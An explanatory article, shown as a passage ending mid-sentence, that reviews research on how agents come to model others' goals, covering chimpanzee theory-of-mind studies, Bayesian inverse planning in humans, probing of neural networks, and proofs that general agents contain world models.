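# When trained agents come to model the goals of others

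## What a model of another agent's goal is and when it pays to have one

A goal model is information inside one agent about what another agent is trying to achieve. The first agent can use it to predict the other or to choose its own actions. People use goal models constantly, and there is good evidence that chimpanzees have them too. Researchers have also looked for them in artificial neural networks, including networks not designed to contain them.

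Two cooks are making soup in a shared kitchen and cannot talk. One needs to put onions in the pot while the other sets bowls on the counter. The first cook turns towards a shelf that holds both onions and bowls, and the second has to choose a job now. If she can tell which job the first cook intends to do, she can take the other. Otherwise she has to guess, and they may both bring onions to the pot.

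Suppose the second cook is a computer program. Its policy is the rule, learned or fixed, by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. Its reward is a number that measures how well things are going, such as one point for each soup. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. Nothing in this procedure refers to other agents, so if the program acquires information about the other cook's goal, either that information helped it earn points or the program acquired it by accident. A training pressure is a feature of the training task that makes an agent score better if it has a certain ability. The question is which training pressures produce goal models.

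Psychologists use a broader term, theory of mind, for the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to an agent and to predict its behaviour from them. The term goes back to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Call and Tomasello (2008) point out in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* that this study was about goals. Beliefs came to dominate the field later.

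### Next moves, skills, goals and motives

Predicting an agent's next move is the simpler ability most likely to be mistaken for having a model of its goal. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person sat on a stool feeding a chimpanzee, with a second bucket of food some metres away. The person then stood up and turned towards that bucket. Chimpanzees normally rushed ahead to meet the person there, but if a walkie-talkie had just called from the same direction, they stayed longer where they were. The person made the same movement in both cases, but the likely reason for it was different.

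An agent's skill and strategy are also distinct from its goal. A slow cook and a fast cook may want the same soup. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a cooking game in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, and the agents' memory came to encode how fast each partner worked. This is a model of skill, since every partner had the same goal. An agent's memory can likewise encode a partner's habit, such as taking the bowls after a delivery, without encoding a goal.

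An agent can model another's goal without sharing it. Motivation here means what an agent's own choices are aimed at, as distinct from what it knows about the aims of others. Among the studies that Call and Tomasello review, some found that chimpanzees hand a person the object the person is straining to reach, and another found that they grab the food a competitor is reaching for. Both responses require the chimpanzee to see what the other is after, but it uses that knowledge to help in the first case and to compete in the second.

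Qi and Vul, in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, make the separation explicit in a formula. Their simulated player X values an outcome at

$$u_X = v_X + \lambda v_Y,$$

where $v_X$ and $v_Y$ are the two players' payoffs and $\lambda$ measures X's concern for the other: positive for an altruist, zero for an egoist, negative for a player who likes to see the other lose. A player with theory of mind also keeps an estimate of the opponent's $\lambda$ and revises it after every move. So it holds two numbers, its own $\lambda$ and its guess about the other's. Learning that the opponent is generous changes the guess and leaves the player's own $\lambda$ where it was. A spiteful player and a kind one can run the same inference.

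Real agents don't come with a labelled $\lambda$. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goals need not be internal properties of an agent, and that goal-directed behaviour may emerge from the agent's interaction with an environment. The definition of motivation above allows for this, since it refers to what choices are aimed at and doesn't specify where in the agent the aim is. A goal model, however, is internal by definition.

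### The value of knowing

When should training favour a goal model? Decision theory supplies most of the answer. Let $G$ be the partner's goal, $a$ the agent's action, and $r(a,G)$ the reward that follows. An agent ignorant of $G$ can do no better than choose the single action with the highest average reward. An agent that knows $G$ can choose the best action for each goal. The difference between the two is

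$$\mathbb{E}_G\left[\max_a r(a,G)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_G\left[r(a,G)\right].$$

This quantity, the value of information, is never negative. It is zero exactly when the same action is best for every goal the other agent might have. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses a positive value of information as the criterion for an incentive to observe something. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines a stricter notion, the response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy makes the decision depend on a variable.

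In a simple case, a partner goes to one of two posts, left or right, and you get 1 for taking the other post and 0 for taking the same one. If the partner chooses each post half the time, you average 0.5 without knowing its goal and 1 if you know it. If it goes left 90% of the time, you can average 0.9 by always going right, so knowing its goal adds only 0.1. If it always goes left, knowing its goal adds nothing.

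Evidence about goals is seldom perfect, which sharpens the contrast between the two partners. If a cue points to the partner's true goal 80% of the time, whichever goal it is, following it raises the average from 0.5 to 0.8 with the even-handed partner but doesn't help with the partner who favours the left. Left remains the better bet for that partner even when the cue points right, because in 100 episodes the cue points right in 18 of the 90 where the goal is on the left and in 8 of the 10 where it is on the right.

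| Partner goes left | Average without knowing the goal | Average when knowing it | Gain from knowing | Gain from a cue that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four conditions follow for a task that rewards a goal model:

1. The goals of others vary. Otherwise a fixed policy can have the one goal built into it, as in the bottom row of the table.
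2. The best action depends on the goal. A cook who must fetch onions whatever her colleague does has no use for knowing what the colleague wants.
3. Evidence about the goal arrives before the choice. It may come from earlier rounds, or from the first steps of the current one by way of inverse planning, which means inferring a goal by asking which goal would have made the observed actions a sensible plan.
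4. No cheaper cue does the job. If you can afford to wait until the partner is standing at a post, you need only look.

These conditions come from reasoning rather than experiments, so they need testing against real cases. They also cover only when a goal model would improve an agent's score. Training may still fail to produce one, for example if the network has too little memory or the training run stops too early.

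Tasks most often fail the last condition. In the example of the two posts, the partner's goal and its next move have so far been the same thing. Suppose instead that the left post stocks firewood and the right post water, and that the partner goes left all morning. If someone swaps the goods overnight, a predictor based on past moves will still predict left, while one that models the partner as wanting firewood will predict right. Training separates the two only in tasks where the same goal calls for different moves on different days.

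Qi and Vul ran tournaments between hand-built players and let the more successful types multiply. The players included tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and players with theory of mind, which infer the opponent's $\lambda$. Tit-for-tat took over as long as every game kept the basic structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other. When payoffs varied without that restriction, tit-for-tat did no better than random choice, and a selfish player with theory of mind did best. But variety alone was not enough for players with theory of mind to take over. In games that varied but treated both players symmetrically, the population settled at about 70% selfish players with no model of the opponent and 30% with one.

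Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, prove a related result for players who keep meeting new outcomes. Naive players treat each new arrangement of outcomes as a fresh problem, while sophisticated players remember what others have preferred and use that knowledge in new arrangements. Within an intermediate range of rates of novelty, one sophisticated strategy eventually displaces all the others, even if its extra complexity is a slight disadvantage. The limits on this range fit the conditions above, since players have no time to learn anyone's preferences if novelty comes too fast, and naive players can master each arrangement separately if it comes too slowly.

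### What behaviour can show

The simplest test of a goal model is to pair the agent with partners it has never met, or to put familiar partners in unfamiliar situations. An agent that has memorised its training partners will fail. Success shows that the agent has learned something general, but this could be about skill or movement rather than goals. Call and Tomasello recommend looking at failures and accidents, because when an action succeeds, its result and its goal look the same to an observer. If someone fumbles with the lid of a box without opening it, and an observer then opens the box, the observer has responded to the goal rather than copied the movements.

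The standard tool for beliefs is the false-belief test, which measures whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the best-known version, in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will think it is. The right answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the marble is.

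Animal researchers have argued for decades over whether any such test works. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, make the most general sceptical case. A low-ranking chimpanzee might leave food alone because a dominant one saw it being hidden. To work out that the dominant saw the food, the chimpanzee must first notice that the dominant was present and facing the food. A rule such as "avoid food that a dominant has faced" would then explain its behaviour without any concept of seeing. Better controls don't help, since each one adds another visible cue that a rule could use.

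They proposed a test meant to avoid this criticism. A chimpanzee first tries on two buckets, one that blocks her view and one that she can see through. Experimenters then watch whom she begs from when people wear them. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, objects that this test is open to the same criticism. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, later ran a version with cloth barriers that look identical from afar. Some apes learned at close range that the barrier was opaque, and others that it was see-through. All the apes then watched the same video, in which a man sees an object go into a box and steps behind the barrier while a rival takes the object away. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object. The other group showed no preference. The result is modest, since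 only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box at the crucial moment, and their first looks did not differ between the groups. Kano and colleagues concede that a rule about unobstructed lines of sight could still explain it.

A single experiment is unlikely to defeat the sceptic's objection, because the sceptic can always add a rule to explain the result. Call and Tomasello's better reply is that, across ten different studies of goals, the sceptic needs a new rule nearly every time, with no evidence that the animals ever learned it.

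That reply is weaker for trained networks, because training gives them an opportunity to learn the rule. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a grid-world version of the chimpanzee food contest. Their agent gained 1,000 points for eating food out of the dominant's sight and lost 1,000 for eating it in full view. The best version took the food in 93% of the cases where it should and kept away in 99% of the cases where it shouldn't. But the dominant's position and direction and the food's position are enough to determine the right choice, and the agent had practised this one task for thousands of episodes, while the chimpanzees had no such practice. Researchers can, however, control a network's training history, so they can hold a situation back and be sure that it is new.

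### Looking inside

If the agent is a network, one can also examine its hidden state, the internal activity that may carry information it has gathered. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the hidden state. It has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $g$ converts the result into the guess $\hat{y}$. For the two posts, one would record hidden states over many rounds, label each with the partner's goal, fit the probe on some rounds and test it on others.

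A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021) reviews this and other limits of the method in *Probing Classifiers*. In the experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could read a property from a network well above chance even when the property was random noise with no bearing on the network's task. A linear probe may also fail because the information is present in a form too complicated for it to read. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where a language model had to find its way across a grid. On one size of grid, a linear probe identified the contents of 39% of the cells, while a small neural network reading the same activity identified 76%.

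Interventions go further by changing a network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. If overwriting "partner wants firewood" with "partner wants water" sends the agent to the other post, the information was affecting its behaviour. Even then, the edit may have acted directly on the agent's choice of post rather than on its model of the partner's goal. Swapping the goods between the posts separates the two explanations, because an edit to the goal should now send the agent to the opposite post from before, while an edit to the choice should send it to the same one.

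A negative result is harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues copied in activity from runs in which the agent or its target stood elsewhere on the grid. Editing a single layer, at the positions in the text where their probes had worked, had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when they edited every layer, and only at certain other positions. Evidently, information can be easy to read in one place but spread so widely that changing it there does nothing. The target was the model's own, not another agent's, so the experiment is more relevant to the method than to how models represent the goals of others.

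## People inferring a goal from movement in a maze

People, unlike grid-world networks, can say how likely they think it is that someone has a particular goal. Psychologists can therefore show them a few movements, collect their guesses as numbers, and check whether a proposed calculation matches them.

The leading proposal is inverse planning, which *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) made precise enough to test. The calculation combines a planner that scores routes by efficiency, a rule for how reliably agents pick the efficient ones, a prior over goals, and Bayes' rule.

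### From a route to a goal

The planner uses a cost for each action. In these mazes, a step up, down or sideways costs 1, a diagonal step costs $\sqrt{2}$, and standing still costs 1. The costs stop once the agent reaches its goal. For a goal $g$, let $C_g(s,a)$ be the expected total cost of taking action $a$ at position $s$ and then continuing to $g$.

Real walkers don't always take the cheapest route, so the calculation needs a choice rule that allows for mistakes. Baker and colleagues use the softmax:

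$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C_g(s,a')}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses its best action. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, the agent chooses worse actions less often, and when $\beta$ is very large it almost never errs.

An observer runs this in reverse. She starts with a prior, meaning her estimate of how likely each goal was before she saw any movement, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

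$$P(g \mid \text{actions}, \text{maze}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid g, \text{maze}) \, P(g \mid \text{maze})$$

Suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between a walker and two possible goals, A and B. Going around the wall has the same cost as going through the gap if the goal is A, but a cost 2 higher if the goal is B. The walker goes around. This example treats each route as a single choice to keep the sums short, although the full model applies the softmax at every step.

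A walker heading for A takes the detour half the time. A walker heading for B takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, which is about 0.12 when $\beta = 1$. If the observer began with even odds, her probability for A after seeing the detour is $0.5/(0.5+0.12)$, or about 0.81.

| Maze and walker | Chance of going around if the goal is A | Chance of going around if the goal is B | Probability of A after the detour |
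|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gap, β = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap, β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Gap, β = 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The walker takes the same path in every row. Her detour is evidence about her goal only if there is a gap that she passed up and we assume she would probably have used it on her way to B.

The result also depends on the prior. An observer who initially thought B nine times as likely as A would give A a probability of only 0.32 with $\beta = 1$, and 0.76 with $\beta = 2$. Avoiding the gap is also stronger evidence for A than using it would be for B. Had the walker gone through the gap, the probability of B would have risen from 0.5 to just 0.64, because people heading for A also use the gap half the time.

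To predict what the agent will do next, the observer works out what it would do under each goal and weights the answers by how probable each goal now is:

$$P(\text{next actions} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_g P(\text{next actions} \mid g)\, P(g \mid \text{actions})$$

If the same walker sets out again with the same goal and $\beta = 1$, this formula gives a 43% chance that she takes the detour again. A prediction based only on her habit would favor the detour, but the goal model doesn't favor it because a walker headed for A has no reason to prefer either route.

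### How closely people follow the calculation

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot crossing a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. Three letters marked the possible goals, and a wall, either solid or with a gap, stood in the way. The cover story described the dots as intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. Each animation paused partway, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it. The 99 animations differed in the wall, the dot's path, the position of one goal and when the pause came.

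The researchers compared three priors over goals. In the fixed-goal model, the agent pursues one letter throughout. In the changing-goal model, it can switch goals after any step, with a probability fitted to the data. In the subgoal model, it can make one stop on the way to its goal. They also tested a last-movement rule, which predicts that the goal is whatever the agent has just moved towards, regardless of the rest of the path.

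The second and third experiments used the same kind of maze. In the second, 16 participants saw a whole path and judged what the agent had wanted at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched an agent reach its goal one or more times and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and the participants' average ratings, adjusted for the extra flexibility of the more complicated models.

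| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | .82 | .57 | −.03 |
| Changing goal | .97 | .95 | .54 |
| Subgoal | .93 | .58 | .96 |
| Last movement | .96 | .91 | .54 |

The last-movement rule does surprisingly well in Experiment 1 because at most of the pauses the agent was plainly heading for one goal, which nearly any method would have identified. Its ratings differed from participants' when the agent had gone around a wall with a gap and its latest steps pointed equally towards A and B. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, the same inference as in the worked example, while the rule rated the two almost equally likely. When the agent then turned clearly towards B, participants switched to B straight away, but the fixed-goal model still rated A more likely. So people use the whole path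 to infer the agent's goal, but they also allow for the goal to change.

Experiment 3 comes closest to the test of a goal model described earlier, in which familiar agents face unfamiliar situations. Participants expected an agent to revisit a spot if it had made a large detour through that spot from several different starting points, but not if an obstacle explained the detour. The last-movement rule doesn't naturally make such predictions, and a version the researchers extended to make them did poorly.

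The changing-goal model fits best in the first two experiments and the subgoal model in the third. Baker and colleagues also calculated which prior best explained the agents' movements, without using the participants' answers, and in all three experiments it was the one that matched the participants best. An ideal learner would therefore have made the same switch, which is a fair answer to the objection that a framework free to swap priors could fit anything. Participants had a lot of help, though. The instructions told them that the dots had goals, and in the first two experiments letters marked the goals. The correlations also concern average ratings, so they don't establish that any single participant reasons this way.

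### Planners who run out of thought, and goals that nobody listed

The softmax is a crude model of human error because it treats each mistake as random and independent of the others, whereas people often go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) includes this kind of failure in its model of the agent. The agent draws a random search budget, which limits how many positions it can examine. It searches for a plan within that budget, carries out the partial plan it finds, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

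In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, not realising that it needed to collect two other keys, and gets stuck. Methods that assume every goal is achievable cannot explain this path. Tan and colleagues' method still infers that the agent wants the blue gem, because a short-sighted agent with that goal might waste the key this way.

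If agents plan only a few steps at a time, the observer also needs less computation, because she doesn't have to solve the entire maze for every goal an agent might have. She can keep a handful of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, extend the plans as she sees new actions, and drop the hypotheses that fit those actions badly. This procedure inferred goals more accurately than a standard method based on noisy optimality, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

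Outside the laboratory, candidate goals aren't marked with letters, which leaves the question of where they come from. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Tan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and participants guess the word as the stack grows. Any English word of three to eight letters was allowed if the blocks could spell it, which left between 145 and 807 possible words per round. Each of the 100 participants played eight of the 16 rounds.

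The proposed model works in two stages. It first guesses words that would complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard guesses that would make the player's actions foolish. Suppose the player has stacked *i* on top of *nk*, and the model guesses "pink". If the player then puts a *t* on top of the *p*, "pink" still naturally completes *ink*, but the model discards it because a player spelling "pink" would not cover the letter they needed next.

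The researchers compared the models with people by measuring how much their distributions of guesses overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two-stage model scored .33 to .36, depending on how many guesses it held at once, and did best with two. Exact inference over every possible word scored .31, and completion without inverse planning scored .30 to .32. Two random halves of the participants overlapped by .44. The models' scores differ only slightly, and the researchers had tuned the models' settings to fit the human answers. Better evidence for the two-stage model comes from rounds designed to make some natural completions irrational, where both it and the participants were considerably more accurate than completion alone.

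When Tan and colleagues varied how the imagined player searches for a plan, a simple search matched people's inferences slightly better than a more informed one. This result is in some tension with the 2020 model. They suggest that people considering many possible goals may not model another person's search in any detail.

All these agents are points on a grid or hands that move blocks without physical effort. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a body. Its model, GenEA, plans at three levels: which block to pick up or put down, how the arms must move to do it, and what gravity then does to the other blocks. The probability of a plan falls exponentially with the kinetic energy of its movements, as in the softmax.

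Their first experiment had 60 participants. In some trials, they saw a hand grasp a block and judged which of two finished structures the person was trying to build. In others, they saw the finished structure and judged which of two first moves had led to it. In one trial of the second kind, removing a yellow block would let a black one drop upright into its final place. Participants slightly preferred the one-handed move that uses this drop, and so did GenEA. When the black block was tilted too far to drop into place, both strongly preferred a two-handed move. Across all trials, GenEA's preferences correlated with people's at $r = .88$, significantly better than those of simple heuristics or a version of the model without physics.

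GenEA also beat a vision-language model, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0, which received written instructions, a few practice questions and pictures of the blocks. But ChatGPT's errors may have come from poor vision rather than poor reasoning about goals, because it had to work out the blocks' positions and properties from the pictures, while Shah and colleagues gave GenEA this information directly. The comparison also includes only one vision-language model, and OpenAI has released stronger ones since.

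### Why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

The wall example assumes, among other things, that the walker can see the whole maze. Suppose instead that the observer thinks there is only an even chance that the walker knows about the gap. A walker who doesn't know about it will go around the wall whichever goal she has, so with $\beta = 1$ the detour raises the probability of A from 0.5 to only 0.57.

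Rationality and desire are just as hard to separate. In the softmax, $\beta$ and the cost difference appear only as a product, so a walker with $\beta = 1$ and a cost difference of 4 behaves exactly like a walker with $\beta = 2$ and a cost difference of 2. Reversing both signs also leaves the product unchanged, so a walker who would gain from the detour but tends to choose the worse option behaves exactly like one who would lose by it and tends to choose the better option.

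The fits of Baker and colleagues show the same trade-off. In Experiment 1, the fixed-goal model matched people best at $\beta = 0.5$ and the changing-goal model at $\beta = 2$. A sudden turn has to be a mistake if the agent can have only one goal, so the fixed-goal model fits better when the agent is assumed to be unreliable (low $\beta$). When goals can change, the same turn may be a sensible move by a reliable agent.

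Arghal and colleagues had a language model move through grid mazes that contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. The path alone can't show whether the key had become a goal in its own right, the model falsely believed it would need the key, or the key was merely a distraction.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is general. The paper describes an agent by a reward function $R$, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the agent's policy $\pi$ completely and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function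 into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just outputs what it does.
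- The agent wants to perform, at each moment, exactly the action it performs, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid every action it performs, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these three explanations is hardly longer than a description of the policy itself. No correct explanation can be much shorter, since running the planner on the reward recovers the policy. Even if the observer excludes these three, any reasonable pair of planner and reward $(p, R)$ has a mirror image $(-p, -R)$, in which the agent has the opposite goal and plans against it. The mirror image fits the behavior equally well and is about as simple.

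The proofs require a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with informal arguments about how much detail a full description of human biases would need. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on this conjecture.

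How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to predict. An observer who has watched only a few walks can't predict the walker's path through a new maze from "she does what she does", but can from "she is heading for A". The mirror image of the true explanation makes the same predictions as the true one in every maze, so practice at prediction would never rule it out. The difference between those two matters to anyone who infers a goal in order to serve it.

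*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows what an agent wants, and that it plans perfectly, may still be unable to predict its next choice, because its past behaviour can be consistent with different beliefs. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has correct beliefs about the effects of both on its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. One set of beliefs consistent with everything the AI has done implies that the first treatment will succeed in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. Another set, equally consistent, implies 80% for the first and 40% for the second, so an observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

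Their theorems limit this uncertainty by bounding the preference gap, the difference in expected success between two decisions according to the agent's own beliefs. An observer can rule a decision out only if some alternative beats it under every set of beliefs that fits the data. In the medical example, the second treatment's advantage over the first could be as low as −0.4, and the first's advantage over the second as low as −0.8, so she can rule out neither. Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range of possible gaps. If she knows that something about the environment will change but not how, she can infer nothing about the agent's choice from its past behaviour.

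Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent whose real aim differs from the one the observer measures. Without an assumption that links the two, behaviour again puts no limit on the preference gap. If at least 90% of successes by the observer's measure are also successes by the agent's own, the lowest possible values in the medical example are −0.64 and −0.82. These are worse than the earlier values but better than −1, the value under complete ignorance.

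### What strong priors can and cannot do

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Baker and colleagues had made a similar point, describing goal inference as an ill-posed problem that requires strong prior knowledge. In their mazes, the assumptions are that agents can see the walls, prefer short routes, and mostly stick to their goals. Given these assumptions, a single detour is good evidence of an agent's goal.

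This reply explains why people reach an answer and why they reach the same one. The answer's accuracy depends on how well their assumptions fit the person in question, and people who share a mistaken assumption will agree just as readily. People also don't share every assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently, and other work in which people changed their minds about which choice in an experiment was rational.

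Assuming that people notice everything, for example, can mislead an observer about what they want. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who all want to reach the same place and are all penalized for hitting a parked car. Drivers who attend to everything steer around both patches of ice on the road, while those with a moderate tendency to overlook ice cross one patch and those with a strong tendency cross both. An observer who assumes they all notice the ice could easily conclude that the drivers who cross it don't mind the risk.

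Banerjee and colleagues then try to recover such tendencies from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers. The method works well for traffic cones, which carry a small penalty when hit. It works less well for parked cars, which are so dangerous that even drivers inclined to ignore them usually take them into account. An observer can therefore sometimes measure these tendencies instead of assuming them, but here the researchers fixed the drivers' goal and rewards in advance. Arghal and colleagues point out that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer designs the environments herself. That result holds only for an agent that sees everything, plans optimally and generalises perfectly, which neither people nor language models do.

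### Where the ability comes from

Shah and colleagues call their inverse planning account computational-level, meaning that it specifies the problem people solve when they infer a goal, and its solution, but not the mental steps they take to reach it. One clue about those steps is that participants answered faster when GenEA favoured one option more strongly, with a correlation of −.54 in the first experiment. But almost any method that handles clear cases more easily would produce that pattern.

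The maze experiments don't show how people infer the goal, either. People might reason from a theory of how agents behave, or they might run their own planning in reverse, asking what they would have to want in order to move like that. Baker and colleagues accept that their model is compatible with both.

A good fit also doesn't show how people acquired the ability. The researchers wrote the penalty for each step, the choice rule and the possible goals into the model by hand rather than training it to learn them. Studies that Baker and colleagues review found that infants of six to twelve months already expect a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal, even after the obstacles change. An ability that appears this early could come largely from evolution, or from months of watching people and learning to reach for things. Adults' ratings of dots in a maze don't show which explanation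 is right, or what pressure favoured goal models in either case.

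## A proof that general agents contain a model of their environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The result holds however the agent acquired that knowledge. Other agents are part of the environment, but whether a generally competent agent must also model what they want depends on what they are like.

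### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

An environment here consists of actions and states, such as the possible arrangements of a kitchen. The transition probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A world model approximates these probabilities to within a bounded error. Richens and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state in full, that the transition probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

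The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in a fixed order, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives, so a maintenance robot might succeed either by carrying out every step of a repair or by finding an engineer.

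A general agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. This is a bound on regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance. If the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

For any such agent with $n$ greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability. If $p$ is the true value and $\hat{p}$ the estimate, the error is limited by

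$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\; p\,(1-p)}.$$

For a transition that happens 30% of the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most 0.05 at depth 201. Even an agent with $\delta = 0.9$ must encode the probabilities accurately if it can handle long enough goals, but the goals must be about eight times as long for the same guarantee.

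### Reading probabilities from the agent's bets

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stove lights on 30% of presses, and the agent must press the button ten times, turning the stove off whenever it lights. At the start, the agent also bets that the stove will light either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and it succeeds only if that bet is right. Its first action shows which bet it chose.

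| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ lightings | Chance of more than $r$ | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 |

An optimal agent switches bets at $r = 3$, so someone who knows nothing about the stove can infer that it lights about three times in ten. More presses give a finer estimate. An agent with $\delta = 0.4$ might switch at 2, because the worse bet's 0.38 chance of winning is just over 60% of the better bet's 0.62. It must still choose the better bet at 1 and 3, so its choices also give an estimate, though a less precise one.

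The proof depends on the goals taking more than one step. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is optimal only for goals that must come true at the next step, its policy gives no information about the size of the transition probabilities, because such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work.

They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

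Most trained agents, however, pursue one reward rather than a large family of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rewards, an optimal policy for a single reward provides $n \log m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas a full list of transition probabilities has 1,900 independent entries. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) shows that even the optimal actions for every possible reward on states and actions don't determine the transition probabilities uniquely, though the optimal actions for rewards that depend on the next state usually do.

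### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

The original proof assumes an agent that sees the whole state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For randomised agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that flips a coin between the two bets on the stove always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices contain no information about the stove.

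Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The goal "at most three lightings in ten" covers 176 sequences of outcomes, but the choice given to these agents need only involve two single sequences, such as five lightings in a row or eight failures in a row. The error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than in the original theorem.

The extension to partial observability is stranger. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. After placing its bet, the agent in the proof moves at random, and with no time limit it eventually makes all the required attempts. It may never notice that it has succeeded, but it must know the transition probabilities to place the right bet. Cifuentes points out that an optimal agent might not need to know them if the goals referred only to what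 it observes.

### From the environment to the agents in it

Suppose a partner follows a fixed policy that depends only on the visible state. The partner is then effectively part of the environment, as Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. If $\pi_B(b \mid s)$ is the chance that the partner takes action $b$, and $T$ describes the physical effects of both agents' actions, then

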